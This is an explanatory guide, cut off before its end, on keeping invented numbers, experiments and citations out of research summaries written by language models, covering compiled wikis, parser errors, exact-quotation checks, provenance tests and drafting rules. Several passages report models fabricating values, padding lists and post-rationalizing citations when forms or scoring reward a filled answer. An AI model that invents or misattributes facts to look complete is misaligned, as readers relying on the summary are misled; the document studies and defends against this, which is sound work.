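# Keeping invented numbers, experiments and code out of research summaries written by language models

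## What a compiled research summary is and how inventions enter it

A compiled research summary is a lasting document, such as a wiki page or a literature review, that a language model writes from a stored set of papers, reports, datasets and code. People keep these summaries because they can't reread forty papers each time a question comes up. Most readers will rely on the summary without ever opening its sources, so it can mislead them if it contains a number, experiment, piece of code or citation that the sources do not support, written as fluently as the text around it. Such an item is an invention, whether the model made it up outright or took a real value and put it in the wrong place.

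### Two origins of a sentence

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Each prediction depends on the model's parameters and its context. The parameters are billions of numbers set by training on a very large amount of text. Many facts are stored across them, but nobody can look up an individual fact there. The context is the text supplied for the current task, which here includes the instructions and the sources. The model uses both in the same calculation, and its output doesn't show which one a token came from. When a summary states that a network trained for 40 epochs, the 40 may come from the paper in the context or from the thousands of other papers in the training text, and the reader can't tell which from the sentence. A citation after it doesn't settle the matter, because the model produces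 the citation by the same process.

A model given the sources relies on them more, but it still draws on what it learned in training. *KARLA* (2026), a proposal for models that query a store of facts as they write, starts from the observation that retrieving documents does not by itself end this reliance. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, measured how strong it is. They gave nine models short statements about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for a sentence or two of prose. Some statements were true, and in others the researchers had swapped a name, date or number for another of the same type. The prompt required every model to use only the input and to keep all values exactly, yet one of them, Llama 4 Scout, gave the correct year of the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, where the input had 2013.

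Such cases were rare. On a five-point scale of faithfulness, the altered statements scored only 0.05 below the true ones on average, and for the largest models the scores were 4.92 and 4.94. Adding an instruction to treat the input as authoritative changed almost nothing. So a capable model will mostly copy a value from its context, even an absurd one. But the experiment always supplied a value. When a paper omits its running time, the model has no value to copy, and its training text contains many running times.

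### The compile-once pattern

Most systems that answer questions over a collection of documents use retrieval. A program splits the files into passages, searches for the few that best match the question and places them in the context, and the model uses them to write an answer. The system keeps nothing from that answer for the next question. *LLM Wiki*, a short text file that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted on April 4, 2026, proposes a different arrangement. The model reads each source when it arrives and works the content into a set of linked pages, so that knowledge is "compiled once and then kept current".

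Karpathy's design has three layers. The first is the raw sources, which the model reads but never changes. The second is the wiki, a folder of plain text files that the model writes and maintains and the owner mostly reads. The third is a rules file, which Karpathy calls the schema, that sets out the form of the pages and the steps for taking in a source or answering a question. The model may change ten to fifteen pages when it takes in one new source, and good answers are added to the wiki as new pages. From time to time the owner asks for a health check, or "lint", a programmers' word for an automatic search for flaws in code. The model then looks for pages that contradict each other, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that nothing links to, missing pages and cross-references, and gaps that a web search could fill.

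No check on that list compares a claim with its source, so a page could pass every check and still report a result that no source contains. Karpathy offers the file as a deliberately abstract sketch, and he prefers to add sources one at a time and read the resulting summaries. That reading may catch many errors, but the file also allows adding many sources at once with less supervision. Nous Research's *Llm Wiki*, a working rules file for the company's Hermes agent, is stricter in some respects. It calls for a stored fingerprint of each raw file, so that later changes can be detected, and for a source marker after paragraphs on pages that draw on three or more sources. The marker names a file but not a place within it, and it is optional on single-source pages. The health check compares pages with one another and raw files with their fingerprints, but it does not compare claims with source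 passages.

The evidence for this pattern is about how well it connects material. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) tested a retrieval system and a compiled wiki on 13 questions about the same 24 papers, with predictions registered in advance. The wiki did much better at connecting findings across papers, but it used about 21 times as many tokens per question. A retrieval system that first broke the question into parts achieved most of the same improvement. Two people also checked a sample of 100 cited claims. By their labels, the cited passages supported 78 percent of the retrieval system's claims and 78 or 86 percent of the wiki's, which does not establish an advantage for either.

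*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) is more favorable. The wiki beat retrieval over 59 questions, and its lead was roughly three times as large on questions that link several pages as on single-topic ones. Its answers also got better grades for being grounded in the material. However, those grades come from a single run, and such grades are fragile. In Cochran's study, two model judges showed almost no agreement on the same broad criterion, with a rank correlation of 0.04. The case for compiling is that it connects information across pages, but whether it also keeps individual claims closer to their sources remains open.

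### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if its sources support everything in it, and true if it matches the world. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinction in *HalluLens*. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and factuality as correctness against an outside authority. A summary can have either property without the other. For example, 1620 is the correct year for the Battle of White Mountain, but it was unfaithful to an input that gave 2013. If a paper misprints its own result, a summary that repeats the misprint is faithful but false.

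A compiled summary's faithfulness is judged only against its stored sources. Training data does not count as a source, although Bang and colleagues use it as the standard for text that a model writes without a supplied document. A correct statement that the model remembered from elsewhere is therefore still an invention if the page presents it as a finding of the sources. This rule is practical because anyone who has the files can test faithfulness, whereas testing truth may take a new experiment. However, a summary that is faithful to a bad paper will repeat its errors.

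### An example paper and its faulty summary

The following paper and all its figures are invented for illustration. Its authors compare two methods, A and B, on one dataset. They train each method three times, using a different random seed (the starting value for the random choices made in training) each time, because a single run can do well by chance.

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
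|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| B | 84.0 | 85.5 | 87.0 | 85.5 |

Both methods train for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. The paper reports no running time, and its code repository holds one short function. Suppose that a model summarizes it in four sentences:

> B averages 87.0. B trains in 2.4 hours. B wins across datasets. B is 3.5 points better.

The 87.0 is a real number, B's score on the third seed, but the average is 85.5. This error is called misattribution, which means attaching a real value or finding to the wrong experiment, metric, condition or source. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that misattribution accounts for most of the unsupported numbers in papers by AI research agents. One of their examples is a standard deviation reported as a mean.

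The 2.4 hours is a fabrication, meaning that nothing in the sources corresponds to it. The sentence containing it is perhaps the most convincing of the four, because papers of this kind often give a training time and 2.4 hours is an ordinary one.

"B wins across datasets" is an example of overreach, a statement wider or stronger than the evidence behind it. B did beat A, and its worst run (84.0) was better than A's best (83.0), but the evidence comes from one dataset. A program that checks only numbers will miss this error because the sentence contains no figure.

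The last sentence is correct, although 3.5 appears nowhere in the paper. It is the difference between the two means, 85.5 − 82.0. A rule that allowed only printed numbers would reject this sentence and accept the first, because 87.0 is in the table. To tell the two sentences apart, a checker needs a record of what each number describes and, for a derived number, the values and operation used to calculate it.

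### Where inventions enter

In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) counts at least four stages behind an answer from a compiled wiki: the original source, the extraction of its text, the model that writes the page and the model that answers from it. Raja notes that a claim can be omitted, distorted or invented at each stage.

Errors can enter before the model summarizes anything, because papers arrive as PDFs or scans and must first be converted by a parser, a program that recovers text and tables from page images. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, tested 44 parser and model configurations on 4,317 pages, and the best scored 90.1 out of 100. They designed their own scoring because the usual measures average similarity over a whole page, so a wrong digit on a long page hardly lowers the score, even though changing 1,250 to 1,350 makes the fact wrong. *How Far Is Document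 Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a separate test with different scoring, tested 58 models on clean, degraded and photographed versions of the same pages, and the best average was 79.69. On one clean page, a parser dropped the label "Social" and its 25 percent weight from a set of environmental, social and governance scores but kept all three scores, so a model reading that text would find one score without a label.

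*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that answers about multi-column pages were 32 percentage points less accurate with machine-read text than with correct text. Conversion could damage the example paper too. If it dropped the headings and the column of means, B's row would end in 87.0, and a reader could mistake that number for the average.

Next comes extraction, in which the model picks out the facts it will use. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256. That figure appears in a regulatory filing, but it is the holding of one member firm. The whole group held 2,854,645. The researchers logged every stage, and the error first became visible at extraction, before any calculation or report writing. Likewise, if a note reads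 "B: 87.0" and omits the words "third seed", careful drafting from the note alone cannot restore them.

Overreach can also begin here. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) reports a manual audit of 64 relations that a system built on GPT-5 had extracted from 25 articles. Half of the relations had passed fact checks and half had failed. Even in the failed half, only 4.2 percent of the elements were outright fabrications, and distortion and over-generalization together accounted for more of the errors than fabrication did. The sample is small, and the system is designed to restrict what the model can add, so a less constrained extractor may well fabricate more.

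The 2.4-hour figure most likely entered during drafting. A page template with a line for training time encourages the model to fill it in, and the section after next discusses why models guess when they could leave a blank. Model size also matters. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, a model judge found unsupported additions in 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the largest models' outputs. For the smallest models, the share was 3.6 percent when they had classed the input as factual and 12.8 percent when they had classed it as fictional. Drafting also favors overreach, because conditions take up words, and a model compressing five papers into a paragraph tends to drop phrases like "on one dataset, over three seeds."

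The compile-once pattern differs most from retrieval during revision, because a bad sentence stays in the wiki and becomes input to later updates, while a bad retrieval answer normally ends with the conversation. The system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026), for instance, compiles each new batch of sources against the current state of the wiki, so the model's input includes its earlier prose along with the new evidence. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies what happens when one agent's unsupported claim becomes another's input, and notes that well-known methods for detecting hallucination examine the output of a single model. A commenter on Karpathy's file raised the same worry, asking how to stop hallucinations from turning into "ground truth" over many updates.

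The example paper shows how this could happen. The page on method B gives its average as 87.0. A later comparison page lists B's lead over A as 5.0 points, which is 87.0 minus A's true mean of 82.0. The subtraction is correct, and a reader who checks it against the wiki pages on A and B will find nothing wrong.

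## Extracting evidence with exact quotations before writing

The comparison page in the example showed B with a 5.0-point lead because nothing linked the 87.0 on the earlier page to a particular cell of the paper's table. This link is easiest to make before the model starts writing. The model first fills in evidence records, each containing one fact and the exact words it came from, and a program discards every record whose quoted words are not in the source. The model then writes from the remaining records.

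### Freezing, converting and addressing the sources

Freezing a source means saving a copy that nobody edits and computing its fingerprint, a short string derived from the file's bytes that changes if any byte does. For a code repository, the identifier of one commit (a saved state of the code) serves as the fingerprint. Authors revise papers and web pages disappear, so without a frozen copy a quotation may be impossible to check a year later.

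The frozen file should be the original, not a summary of it. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes 5.5 million records of plant and animal traits, nearly all with a quotation. One model extracted the records from an encyclopedia that another model had written. As Wang points out, checking the quotations covers only the step from the encyclopedia to the records. If the encyclopedia gives the wrong size for a plant, the record will quote the mistake exactly. A wiki page used as a source for other wiki pages has the same weakness.

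Next, a parser converts each file to text. This text needs to be frozen too, and the parser's name and version recorded, because the addresses in the next step refer to positions in the text, and a different parser would shift them.

Each passage then gets an address, such as a page, a paragraph and the positions of its first and last characters. A table cell also needs its row and column. In the example paper, B's row contains 85.5 twice, as the score on the second seed and as the mean. A text search for "85.5" finds both, so the cell's address is the only way to distinguish them.

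### What conversion does to tables

Tables hold most of the numbers a research summary reports, and parsers often damage them. In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) placed 451 tables from recent papers on 100 synthetic PDF pages. They had the typesetting code for every table, so they knew what each cell should contain. They ran 21 parsers on the pages, and a model judge scored each result from 0 to 10. Average scores ranged from 9.55 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 2.10 for GROBID, a parser made for scientific documents. PyMuPDF4LLM, which reads the text stored in the PDF without interpreting the page image, scored 5.25.

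The best parsers got full marks on more than 70 percent of the tables. Horn and Keuper inspected the output of the top two and found altered values and cells attached to the wrong headers. The pages were clean and contained no scans, so the parsers may do worse on an ordinary collection of papers.

The most harmful errors can be a single character long. In one illustration, 1.12 loses its decimal point and becomes 112, and −2.8 loses its minus sign. The usual similarity scores barely penalize such errors but do penalize harmless differences in layout. The best of those scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, compared with 0.93 for the model judge that Horn and Keuper adopted. Some parsers often skip a table altogether but copy the others almost perfectly. This fault is safer for a research summary because a missing table is easier to notice than a wrong digit.

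No quotation check can repair this damage, because the check compares the quotation with the converted text. If the parser turned 85.5 into 855, then "855" is a perfectly exact quotation. The best protection is to avoid conversion and use the authors' typesetting code or data files where they exist. Otherwise, a program can convert each table with two parsers and send any cells that differ to a person, who looks at the page image. Simple arithmetic helps too: B's three scores average 85.5, so a mean of 855 would stand out. (Conversion also garbles reference lists, which can make a real reference look fake when a program later checks the citations.)

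### The fields of an evidence record

A record must contain enough information for a writer who never sees the source. The record below describes method B's mean in the example paper.

| Field | Entry | Later error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Score of method B | Giving B a result that belongs to A |
| Value | 85.5 | Misremembering or rounding the number |
| Unit | Score points | Reading the number on another scale |
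| Condition | One dataset, 40 epochs | "B wins across datasets" |
| Statistic | Mean over seeds | Reporting 87.0, a single run, as the average |
| Sample | Three runs, one per seed | Presenting three runs as strong evidence |
| Quotation | Header row: "Method, Seed 1, Seed 2, Seed 3, Mean"; B's row: "B, 84.0, 85.5, 87.0, 85.5" | Stating a value that no source contains, such as "2.4 hours" |
| Location | Fingerprint of the file; results table, row B, column "Mean" | Citing the second-seed cell, or a later version of the paper |

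The quantity field should name the entity as narrowly as the source does. In the Point72 case, a record that named the member firm would have exposed the mistake before anyone used the number. The unit field matters because a model can copy the digits correctly and still get the amount wrong. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on reading satellite test reports and filling in 76 fields. In a version of the reports that gave accelerations in metres per second squared, one model copied four of the numbers without converting them and labelled them as g, the unit of standard gravity, so a level of 2 g became 19.6 g. A program caught the error by comparing the unit in the record with the unit in the quotation.

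It also helps to store which model made each record, and when. Wang keeps the results of different extraction runs side by side instead of overwriting them. Of the 2,064 traits with results from more than one version, 26.5 percent had conflicting values. A person can't tell from the conflict alone which value is right, but can use it to decide which traits to check.

### The quotation check

A model may not follow an instruction such as "quote exactly", so a program needs to enforce it. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a tool that proposes research projects. Significant claims must trace to a retrieved record or be marked as supplied by the model, and validation programs enforce this rule.

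1. Reject the record if the quotation is empty or very short. An empty string occurs in every text, and "85.5" alone occurs in too many places.
2. Make normalised copies of the quotation and of the passage at the stated address. In both, reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to one space, replace ligatures (joined letters such as "ﬁ") with separate letters, and give all dashes and quotation marks one plain form. Rejoin a word that a hyphen splits across two lines, but only if both halves consist of letters.
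3. For each character in the normalised passage, keep its position in the original.
4. Search the passage for an exact match.
5. If there is none, find the stretch of the passage with the smallest edit distance from the quotation, meaning the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Accept it only if the distance is below a small limit and every digit, decimal point, sign, unit and negating word is identical.
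6. On success, store the source's own characters and their address. Otherwise, reject the record and log the reason.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) requires at least two words and eight characters in the first step. It goes no further than exact matching, so the quotation must be one unbroken stretch of the passage. The last step follows Horn and Keuper, who use the model's text only to locate the quotation and then copy the literal characters from the parser's output, which keeps the model's small copying errors out of the record.

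Normalising text can change numbers, so it needs care. The standard Unicode procedure that separates ligatures also turns raised digits into ordinary ones, so 10³ becomes 103. If a program removes hyphens at line ends without checking the surrounding text, a range of 5-10 broken across two lines becomes 510. Both changes can make two different numbers look the same, but they are otherwise harmless in a temporary copy used for matching, as long as the record keeps the original characters.

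Even so, normalising is worthwhile. In *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to locate 18,580 quotations in 1,020 chemistry papers. Plain text search found 43.6 percent of them, so a checker that relied on it would reject more than half, mostly because of line breaks, symbols and superscripts. Normalising the text, with approximate matching as a fallback, raised the share found to about 92 percent, and human reviewers judged nearly all of those matches correct.

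The approximate match is the risky part. Liu and colleagues accept a stretch of text if at least 80 percent of the words line up in order, which is reasonable when a person will look at the highlighted passage but would be far too lenient as a test of truth. If a source reads "The gain was not significant at the 5 percent level" and the model's quotation omits "not," nine of the ten words still line up, so the quotation scores 0.9 and passes with its meaning reversed. Changing 85.5 to 87.5 in "B averages 85.5 over three seeds" alters only one character out of 32. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging whether research ideas are new, is looser still. It counts a quotation as verified if its confidence score is above 0.6, and it calculates that score from pieces in which at least 60 percent of the words match. The fifth step requires digits and negations to match exactly because they are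 short, so any measure of overall similarity gives them little weight.

Models also join separate pieces of text into one quotation. *GRACE* (2026), which builds questions about Canadian law, found that its model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. Each piece was genuine, but a plain search for the joined text would have flagged it as fabricated. *GRACE* accepts such a quotation if each fragment occurs word for word. Wu and colleagues also require the fragments to appear in their original order. A record should keep the fragments separate and mark the gap, because the missing words may contain an exception.

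### What the check costs

Wang's filter, which accepts only exact matches, rejected 9.46 percent of 10.8 million candidate entries. In another 37.5 percent, the model found no support for a value and left it blank. However, a later audit found that only 90.12 percent of the quotations in the stored records matched the encyclopedia's text word for word, though all of them should have. About 1 percent of the records had no quotation. The finished collection therefore needs the same check as the incoming entries.

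Wu and colleagues measured how many correct values a strict quotation check discards. They compared the extracted values with a reference set, using precision (the share of accepted values that are right) and recall (the share of right values that the system accepts). After the check, precision was perfect in nine of ten runs and 0.995 in the other. This result is somewhat optimistic because it depends partly on keyword rules that the researchers wrote after seeing the errors. Recall fell as low as 0.893. The check emptied 61 fields, 53 of which had held correct values, usually with an abbreviated or incomplete quotation.

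When a model has already read the source well, a failed quotation is only weak evidence that the value is wrong. It is still right to leave the value out, because nobody can trace it, but it makes sense to ask the model again. Wu and colleagues sent the failed fields back to the same model once, with only the relevant part of the report. On held-out test versions of the reports, this retry and a rule for shortened quotations together meant that their strictest policy blocked one correct configuration instead of four.

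### What a true quotation cannot show

An exact quotation can still fail to support the record. The satellite reports gave 65 g as the limit on the vibration response. One of Wu and colleagues' models entered it as the threshold for aborting a test, but the reports never gave a number for that threshold. The general check passed the record because the quotation was real and contained "65 g," and only a rule that checked for words about aborting removed it. In the example paper, a record that gave 87.0 as B's mean and quoted B's row would also pass the general check.

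Checking for exact quotations also fails to catch omissions. Two of the errors that Wu and colleagues planted in the extracted data were shortened lists. One lacked a test axis, and the other gave one aborted run instead of two. Everything left in the lists was in the reports, so the quotations were exact. A second model that read the same reports caught both errors. Having a second model read the source is a useful safeguard for any record that is meant to be complete, such as a list of all the datasets in a study.

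A quotation can also mislead when it is read out of context. The quoted sentence may describe an earlier study, a hypothesis or a result that the authors later reject, and the quotation alone may not show which. Wang states that a word-for-word match does not establish that the quotation supports the value or that the value is correct. In a separate audit of 100 records, every quotation supported its value, but most were short phrases from simple descriptive text. Research papers are likely to be harder because they contain many conditions and comparisons.

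### Testing whether a passage is enough

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) propose a test that a program can run to check whether sentences from a document support a model's answer. Provenance is the recorded path from a statement back to its place in a source. They call a set of sentences verifiable provenance if the same model, given the same question and only those sentences, produces an answer equivalent to the one it gave from the whole document.

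The researchers first tried simply asking a model which sentences its answer came from. On five collections of 500 questions each, the chosen sentences reproduced the answer 65 percent of the time on average for GPT-4o mini, 74 percent for GPT-4o and 53 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. They describe this as roughly half failing, although the average failure rates were between 26 and 47 percent. These models are well behind the current ones, so failure rates may be lower now. Retrieving the most similar tenth of the document did no better, with success rates from 49 to 78 percent.

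Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, searches for a short passage that passes the test. Trying every combination of sentences is impossible, since n sentences have 2ⁿ subsets. Removing one sentence at a time from the full document is feasible but slow. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP first splits the document into 20 blocks, ranks them by similarity to the question and answer, and adds blocks in that order until the model gives the same answer again. If the first eight or so are not enough, it switches to a binary search over the ranking. It then deletes sentences from the selected blocks, first one, then two, then four, as long as the answer stays the same, and goes back to single sentences when a deletion changes it. It stops when removing any one sentence would change the answer.

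On the scientific papers, the recommended version kept 3.3 percent of the text, about 300 tokens, in eight seconds and at 1.3 times the cost of the original question. Across the five collections, the passages ranged from 2.8 to 11.3 percent of the document and the cost from 1.1 to 1.4 times. The passages always reproduced the answer because the search returns only passages that do. Two collections of questions about tables offer a more independent test, since the correct rows were known. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96 to 100 percent of the questions, compared with 58 to 83 percent for models that named the rows directly. In a small user study, eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for retrieved passages.

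The test has limits. If the model's answer is wrong, a passage that reproduces it only shows where the mistake came from. A passage can also give the right answer by accident. For example, a model asked for a paper's publication year may find the same year in a reference to a different paper. This is a particular problem with averages. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the single number 3 can pass as sufficient evidence. The same problem arises in the example paper, where B's second-seed score happens to equal its mean. Some passages were enough for the model but not for people. One listed an officer under the heading "Use of force details," and readers could not tell whether the officer had used force.

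For evidence records, a lighter version of the test is enough. A program gives the model the quotation, with its table headings, and asks for the quantity named in the record. If the answer differs from the stored value, the quotation is too short or the record is wrong. For example, a model given the header row and B's full row should answer 85.5 when asked for B's mean, which would expose a record that stored 87.0.

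### Choosing passages before or after writing

The alternative is to let the model write first and look for support afterwards. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared adding citations to a finished draft with producing them during writing. On one set of general questions, the most advanced method for citing afterwards included 75 percent of the expected citations, while the most advanced method for citing during writing included 37 percent. For verifying single claims, citing during writing was more accurate (94 percent against 75) but included far fewer of the expected citations (27 percent against 74). On a scientific dataset, the two were almost equal. Human reviewers found citations that were made up or came from outside the collection in 37 percent of outputs cited afterwards and 41 percent of those cited during writing. Saxena and colleagues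 recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work.

That advice makes sense if the aim is to cite as many relevant sources as possible. It helps less with inventions, because neither method limits what the model may write. Searching for support afterwards also risks what *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization, where the model settles on an answer without regard to the documents and then looks for one that seems to support it. To test for this, the researchers took a statement that the model had previously cited, added it to an unrelated document, and checked whether the model would then cite that document. They concluded that the behavior is probably common. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one citation in seven is unfaithful in this sense on questions drawn from Wikipedia,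 and training models with rewards for correct answers did not reduce the rate. Such a citation may still support its sentence, but a model that has already written "2.4 hours" may also settle for a paragraph that discusses training without giving a time.

In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model selects its evidence before it writes. It copies relevant spans from the documents, and a program drops any it cannot find there. The model then groups the remaining spans into planned sentences and writes each sentence from its group, which serves as the sentence's citation. These citations were on average 45 times shorter than those of a standard method that cites whole documents, and people checked them in roughly half the time (22 seconds against 47 for summaries, and 35 against 59 for answers to questions).

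Human reviewers found that the cited spans fully supported 94.4 percent of sentences in answers to questions, compared with 87.6 percent for the standard method. In summaries of several news articles, the standard method did better, with 89.3 percent against 79.9. The comparison somewhat favors the standard method, because a whole document is more likely than a short span to contain what a sentence needs. Of the 109 sentences that failed, about 42 percent were partly supported, and the missing details were often right next to the selected span. The model could see the surrounding text while it wrote, and some details from that text ended up in its sentences.

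For a compiled summary, the leak suggests giving the writer the evidence records instead of the full documents. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) goes further and answers questions about research papers using only extracted passages. This leaves almost no room for invention, but unlike a writer working from records, it cannot combine findings from many papers into one account. The writer should also see the preceding text. Slobodkin and colleagues compared 113 sentences written with and without it, and about 30 percent fitted together better when it was included.

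## What the writer must do when the sources are silent

A model that writes only from evidence records will eventually reach a question the records don't answer. The example paper gives no running time, so no record contains one. If the page template has a line for running time, the model can leave it blank or invent an entry such as "2.4 hours". Models often invent one, partly because of how developers train and test them and partly because of how people phrase the request.

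### Why a demand for complete coverage produces inventions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models learn to guess in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns it can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model can only know those it has seen and retained. The researchers prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This limit applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, which pretraining encourages. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid every error, but it would imitate the text poorly. A running time is like a birthday because a reader can't work it out from the rest of the paper.

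Later training should correct this habit, but developers tune and rank their models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and admitting ignorance scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy because it got 24 percent right, but it declined only 1 percent and got 75 percent wrong.

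Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a model that is half sure loses 4 points on average by guessing. Giving the model documents to search doesn't remove the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The argument rests on proofs and a survey of benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to measure how much it would reduce invention.

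A person who asks for a summary can create the same incentive by requiring an entry on every line. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asked what people were saying in the replies. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer in prose, it invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the mood of the replies, it invented one in all 40. When the form also offered the value "insufficient evidence", it invented none. On the form without that option, ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction in every trial.

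The extra option did not help every model. The nine open-weight models, all fairly small, still invented answers in 60 to 100 percent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90 percent. A separate instruction not to infer the mood had no effect on four of the six models tested with required fields. The type of field also mattered. In a second set of forms, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because the field accepted only a fixed list of moods. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field took free text and the model could write that none was available.

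Asking for a minimum number of items has a similar effect. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, had eight open-weight models list items such as the requests in an email, using 558 documents with known item counts. When a document held fewer items than the minimum, 55.4 percent of the lists were too long, compared with 34.5 percent when the form set no minimum. One model, asked for at least three requests, listed the only real one, the sentence after it and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Most of the padding was real text of this kind. About half of the extra entries appeared in the source, so the quotation check from the previous section would accept many of them. A template for a research page should not ask for "three limitations" if the paper may state only one.

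### What pages written from memory contain

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, without any sources or the ability to search. GPT-5-mini wrote around a million of them. The first article was about the engineer Vannevar Bush. Its links supplied the next topics, and each new article's links supplied more. A program removed duplicates and terms too general to deserve an article.

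To audit the result, the researchers drew 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random. Another model extracted up to ten factual claims from each article, and a program fetched evidence using only the name of the subject, so the article could not influence the search. The second model then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. For the 567 subjects that Wikipedia covered, it supported an average of 68.4 percent of an article's claims, refuted 1.2 percent and left 30.5 percent unverifiable.

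For subjects missing from Wikipedia, the program searched 133 selected websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. It found usable evidence for 311 of these 433 subjects. For those 311, the evidence supported 57.6 percent of claims, refuted 0.6 percent and left 41.8 percent unverifiable. A person reviewed 99 of the labels based on Wikipedia, 33 from each category, and judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. The labelling model had therefore called slightly too many claims refuted.

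The unverifiable share grew as the subjects became more obscure, from 4 percent one link away from Vannevar Bush to 43 percent six links away. The refuted share stayed at 2 percent or less throughout. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model knows things that reference works do not cover. Some of the unverifiable claims are surely true, but the audit can't show how many, and a fluent invention about an obscure subject would receive the same label. In a compiled summary, all of them would count as inventions, even the true ones. Spot checks can also give false comfort, because someone who looks only for statements that a reference work contradicts would find almost nothing wrong with these articles.

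### Four drafting rules

The rules below are close to those that *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) sets for models that help draft research papers.

1. Use only the supplied records. Attach the record's identifier to every factual statement, and leave out anything remembered from training, even if it is certainly correct.
2. Mark gaps. If the template or outline asks for something that no record contains, write a gap marker, a visible placeholder that names the missing information, and go on to the next point.
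3. Label inferences. If a statement follows from the records but none of them states it, name the records and explain the step.
4. Keep hedges. Carry over words such as "may" and conditions such as "on one dataset", and do not remove them when improving the style.

Jha and colleagues also label every claim in a draft as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder. A section can't go forward until the responsible person has accepted any important assumptions and placeholders in it. Only grounded facts and inferences belong in a finished summary as statements about the sources. An assumption, such as a guess that the authors used ordinary hardware, should become a gap marker.

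Suppose that the template for a page about the example paper has six lines. The model should fill them in as follows.

| Template line | What the records contain | Entry on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | One dataset | One dataset |
| Training length | 40 epochs | 40 epochs |
| Running time | Nothing | [Running time: not reported in the paper or its code] |
| Average score of B | 85.5, mean over three seeds | 85.5, mean over three seeds |
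| B's lead over A | Means of 85.5 and 82.0 | 3.5 points, calculated as 85.5 − 82.0 |
| Results on other datasets | Nothing | [Other datasets: no results reported] |

The model can legitimately infer the lead of 3.5 points because both numbers are in the records. It cannot infer a running time, which would require the time per epoch as well as the number of epochs. Calling "about two hours" an estimate would not help, because the estimate would rest on other papers. "Not tested" would be too strong for the last entry, because the authors may have tried other datasets without reporting the results.

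"Not reported" is a claim about the paper, and a missing record is weak evidence for it. The extraction step may have missed the running time, for example, or the quotation check may have discarded it. A writer that sees only the records should therefore start with "no record found". A program can then search the frozen copies of the paper and code for words such as "hours", "runtime" and "GPU", and a second model can read the likely passages. "No record found" should change to "not reported" only if neither the program nor the second model finds the running time.

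To make honest answers easy, every field in the form should allow either free text or an explicit value for missing information, and no list should have a minimum length. Programs that check a form often send a rejected answer back to the model with the error message, which can undo these precautions. When Barali and Paudel sent back lists shorter than the minimum in this way, the share of lists that had more items than the true count rose from 10 to 69 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models they tested.

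### How well the rules work

Jha and colleagues tested a short version of their rules in four experiments with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Programs did all the scoring, so no model judged another model's work.

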